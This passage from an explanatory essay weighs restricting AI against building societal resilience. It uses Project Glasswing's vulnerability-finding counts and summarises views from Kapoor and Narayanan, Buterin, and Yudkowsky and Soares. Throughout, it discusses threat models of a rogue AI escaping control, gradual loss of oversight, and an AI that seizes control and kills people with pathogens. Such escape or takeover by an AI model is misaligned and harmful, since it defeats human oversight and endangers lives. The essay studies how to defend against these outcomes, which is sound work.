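A barrier at one stage often gives defenders at another stage time to prepare. If server checks delay the AI for a month, utilities can install patches and hospitals can test their generators. If they don't, the AI faces the same defenses a month later.

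Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to generate ideas and make no claims about how well particular measures work. Their loss-of-control example is gradual, unlike a sudden escape. Institutions hand important decisions to AI over time until people can no longer oversee them. This can happen without anyone breaking through a barrier, so the main defense is to limit which decisions people delegate.

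### What defenders did with early access

The largest public test of a head start is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which began on 7 April and gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued a release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

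Fixing other people's software has gone much more slowly. Anthropic also scans open-source programs, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
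| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and under 2 percent of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

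Critics see Project Glasswing as closer to marketing. Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest.

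Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked as fixed, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The wider count was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It rose by 208 in about two months, so fixing had not stalled. But at that pace, the 4,458 remaining reports would take more than three years to clear, and the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best proprietary ones.

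Some of those reports will not need a fix. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, and the other nine were awaiting assessment. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. A false alarm can take up hours that a maintainer could have spent on a dangerous flaw.

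VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the program aims to repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so the number could be low because the flaws were useless to attackers or because the repairs came in time.

Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product, which uses a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, without having to persuade a stranger to accept each report. OpenAI reported in June that its tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. These totals come from the companies, and it is hard to tell from them how serious the flaws were. Outsiders cannot see most of what Glasswing's partners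 repair in their own products, so the public count understates what early access has achieved.

More checking before a report goes out seems to help. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report that a GitHub and Microsoft pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen runs a smaller search that verifies every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports, though a search that small may not scale.

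Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, according to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By October, the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Sending reports unchecked removes the queue for checking them, but it lengthens the maintainers' own queue unless they have staff or good tools for sorting the reports.

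OpenAI is also trying to help with the repairs. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers handle flaws that AI has found. The company has also begun letting approved security companies use its models to protect their customers. This could help a small hospital more than direct access to a model that nobody on its staff knows how to use.

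Slow repairs are also becoming riskier. Developers have traditionally kept flaws secret for weeks while they prepare fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now protects users less because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

Readiness is harder to measure for a whole country than for software, where there are at least figures to debate. The International AI Safety Report described efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested in February 2026. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to measure Australia's readiness using public data on its vulnerability, emergency response and longer-term preparations. They found useful figures on health security but no cybersecurity index with enough detail. Without an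 agreed standard of adequacy, they could identify gaps but not say whether Australia was ready.

### Four ways to divide the effort

The protection a government gains is the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of preparation. Suppose it has ten units of money. Each unit spent on restricting AI adds one month of delay, and each unit spent on preparation secures one more hospital per month. Spending all ten on restrictions gives ten months in which no hospital becomes safer, and spending all ten on preparation also secures none if there is no time. An even split gives five months at five hospitals per month, which secures 25 hospitals.

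If the market provides a three-month buffer without any spending on delay, putting all 10 units into preparation secures 3 × 10, or 30. The best division is 3.5 units on delay and 6.5 on preparation, which secures (3 + 3.5) × 6.5, or about 42. People who disagree about the right split often disagree about how much time a restriction can add, or whether preparation can work at all.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The argument for restricting AI first is that a single successful attack with a pathogen could kill millions, and society cannot secure every target beforehand. Restricting the AI also covers kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Toner agrees that such attacks are a real danger and that society is not ready for them, but rejects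 indefinite restriction because it would have to cover ever smaller computers, becoming more invasive and less effective over time.

Arms control scholars Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) give some support to acting at the source. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, they argue that leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that the companies' decisions about releasing models directly affect the risk.

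Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", argue instead for putting resilience before restriction in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider restriction brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. If it gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare. To make it last, governments would have to control open-weight models, access to hosted ones and eventually research. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the whole system, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defenses.

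The main precedent cited is automated bug-finding software. For years, these tools have searched for flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. Biological attacks require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as AI, so society can still intervene after an attacker has the AI.

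Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to take down major websites, and that temporary limits on access may help. They also admit that resilience requires cooperation among many agencies and organizations, which the US government handles badly. The backlog of open-source repairs supports that worry. A related RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), would also put resilience ahead of winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down, though it is mainly about conflict between states.

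Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as clean indoor air, open-source vaccines and verified software. In July 2025 he applied this idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one ending, an AI that has gained control kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens. Buterin objected that the AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argued that a world with the medical advances the scenario predicts should also be much better at detecting and blocking a pathogen.

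He does not rely on defense alone. In January 2025 he suggested that the world prepare a way to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, purely to buy time. He objects to concentrating defenses in one trusted government or company because a rogue AI, or an abusive ruler, could then capture them all at once. The plan's weakness is that many people have to adopt the defenses before the attack, since even the safest technology cannot protect a building that lacks it.

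In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that societal defenses cannot stop a superintelligence. A beginner playing a chess champion can predict that the champion will win without knowing which moves the champion will make. Similarly, people can expect a superintelligence to defeat them without knowing how. It might use a technology they have not imagined and so cannot prepare for, much as the Aztecs could not have prepared for guns.

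Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence. They suggest that monitoring should start at about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, roughly one server. They think defenses against weaker AI may save lives but won't change the final outcome, and that extra time helps only if people use it to stop the race. Their argument is strong if superintelligence arrives before anyone can stop it, but less so if people first meet and learn from many weaker rogue systems, or if physical and mathematical limits protect some of what matters most.

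### The assumptions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes from three assumptions about the attack. The table shows what must be true for each view to be right, which its supporters do not always state.

| View | The rogue AI's lead in ability | Warning time | Open routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction first | Even a small lead is dangerous | Too short to secure every target | Too many to close one by one |
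| Resilience first | Small, because defenders have similar tools | Months, if governments use them | Many, but most have later steps to block |
| Decentralized defense | Small, if defenses improve along with AI | Years, perhaps with a pause | Few, once broad protections are common |
| No defense holds | Overwhelming | Possibly none | Some that nobody can foresee |

In AISI's Zero Energy test, a defense that had always held failed every time against one new generation of OpenAI's models, at least with no security team present. This is worrying because a rogue AI may not need to be superintelligent to have a decisive advantage over organizations with older defenses.

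Warning time depends on where the AI comes from. Defenders may have months to prepare for abilities that reach them through open-weight models, but no time if the first system with those abilities escapes. This favors dividing the work according to Toner's distinction. Limits on very large training runs are most useful against new and unfamiliar abilities, while resilience is most useful against abilities that will soon be widely available.

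Of these assumptions, people can do most to change the number of open routes. Each hospital with offline backups and each building with clean air closes several routes at once, however large the attacker's lead is. But nobody can count the routes that remain, and a superintelligence might find one that nobody has listed. Preparation can therefore make a rogue AI's task harder, but it cannot guarantee that the task is impossible.
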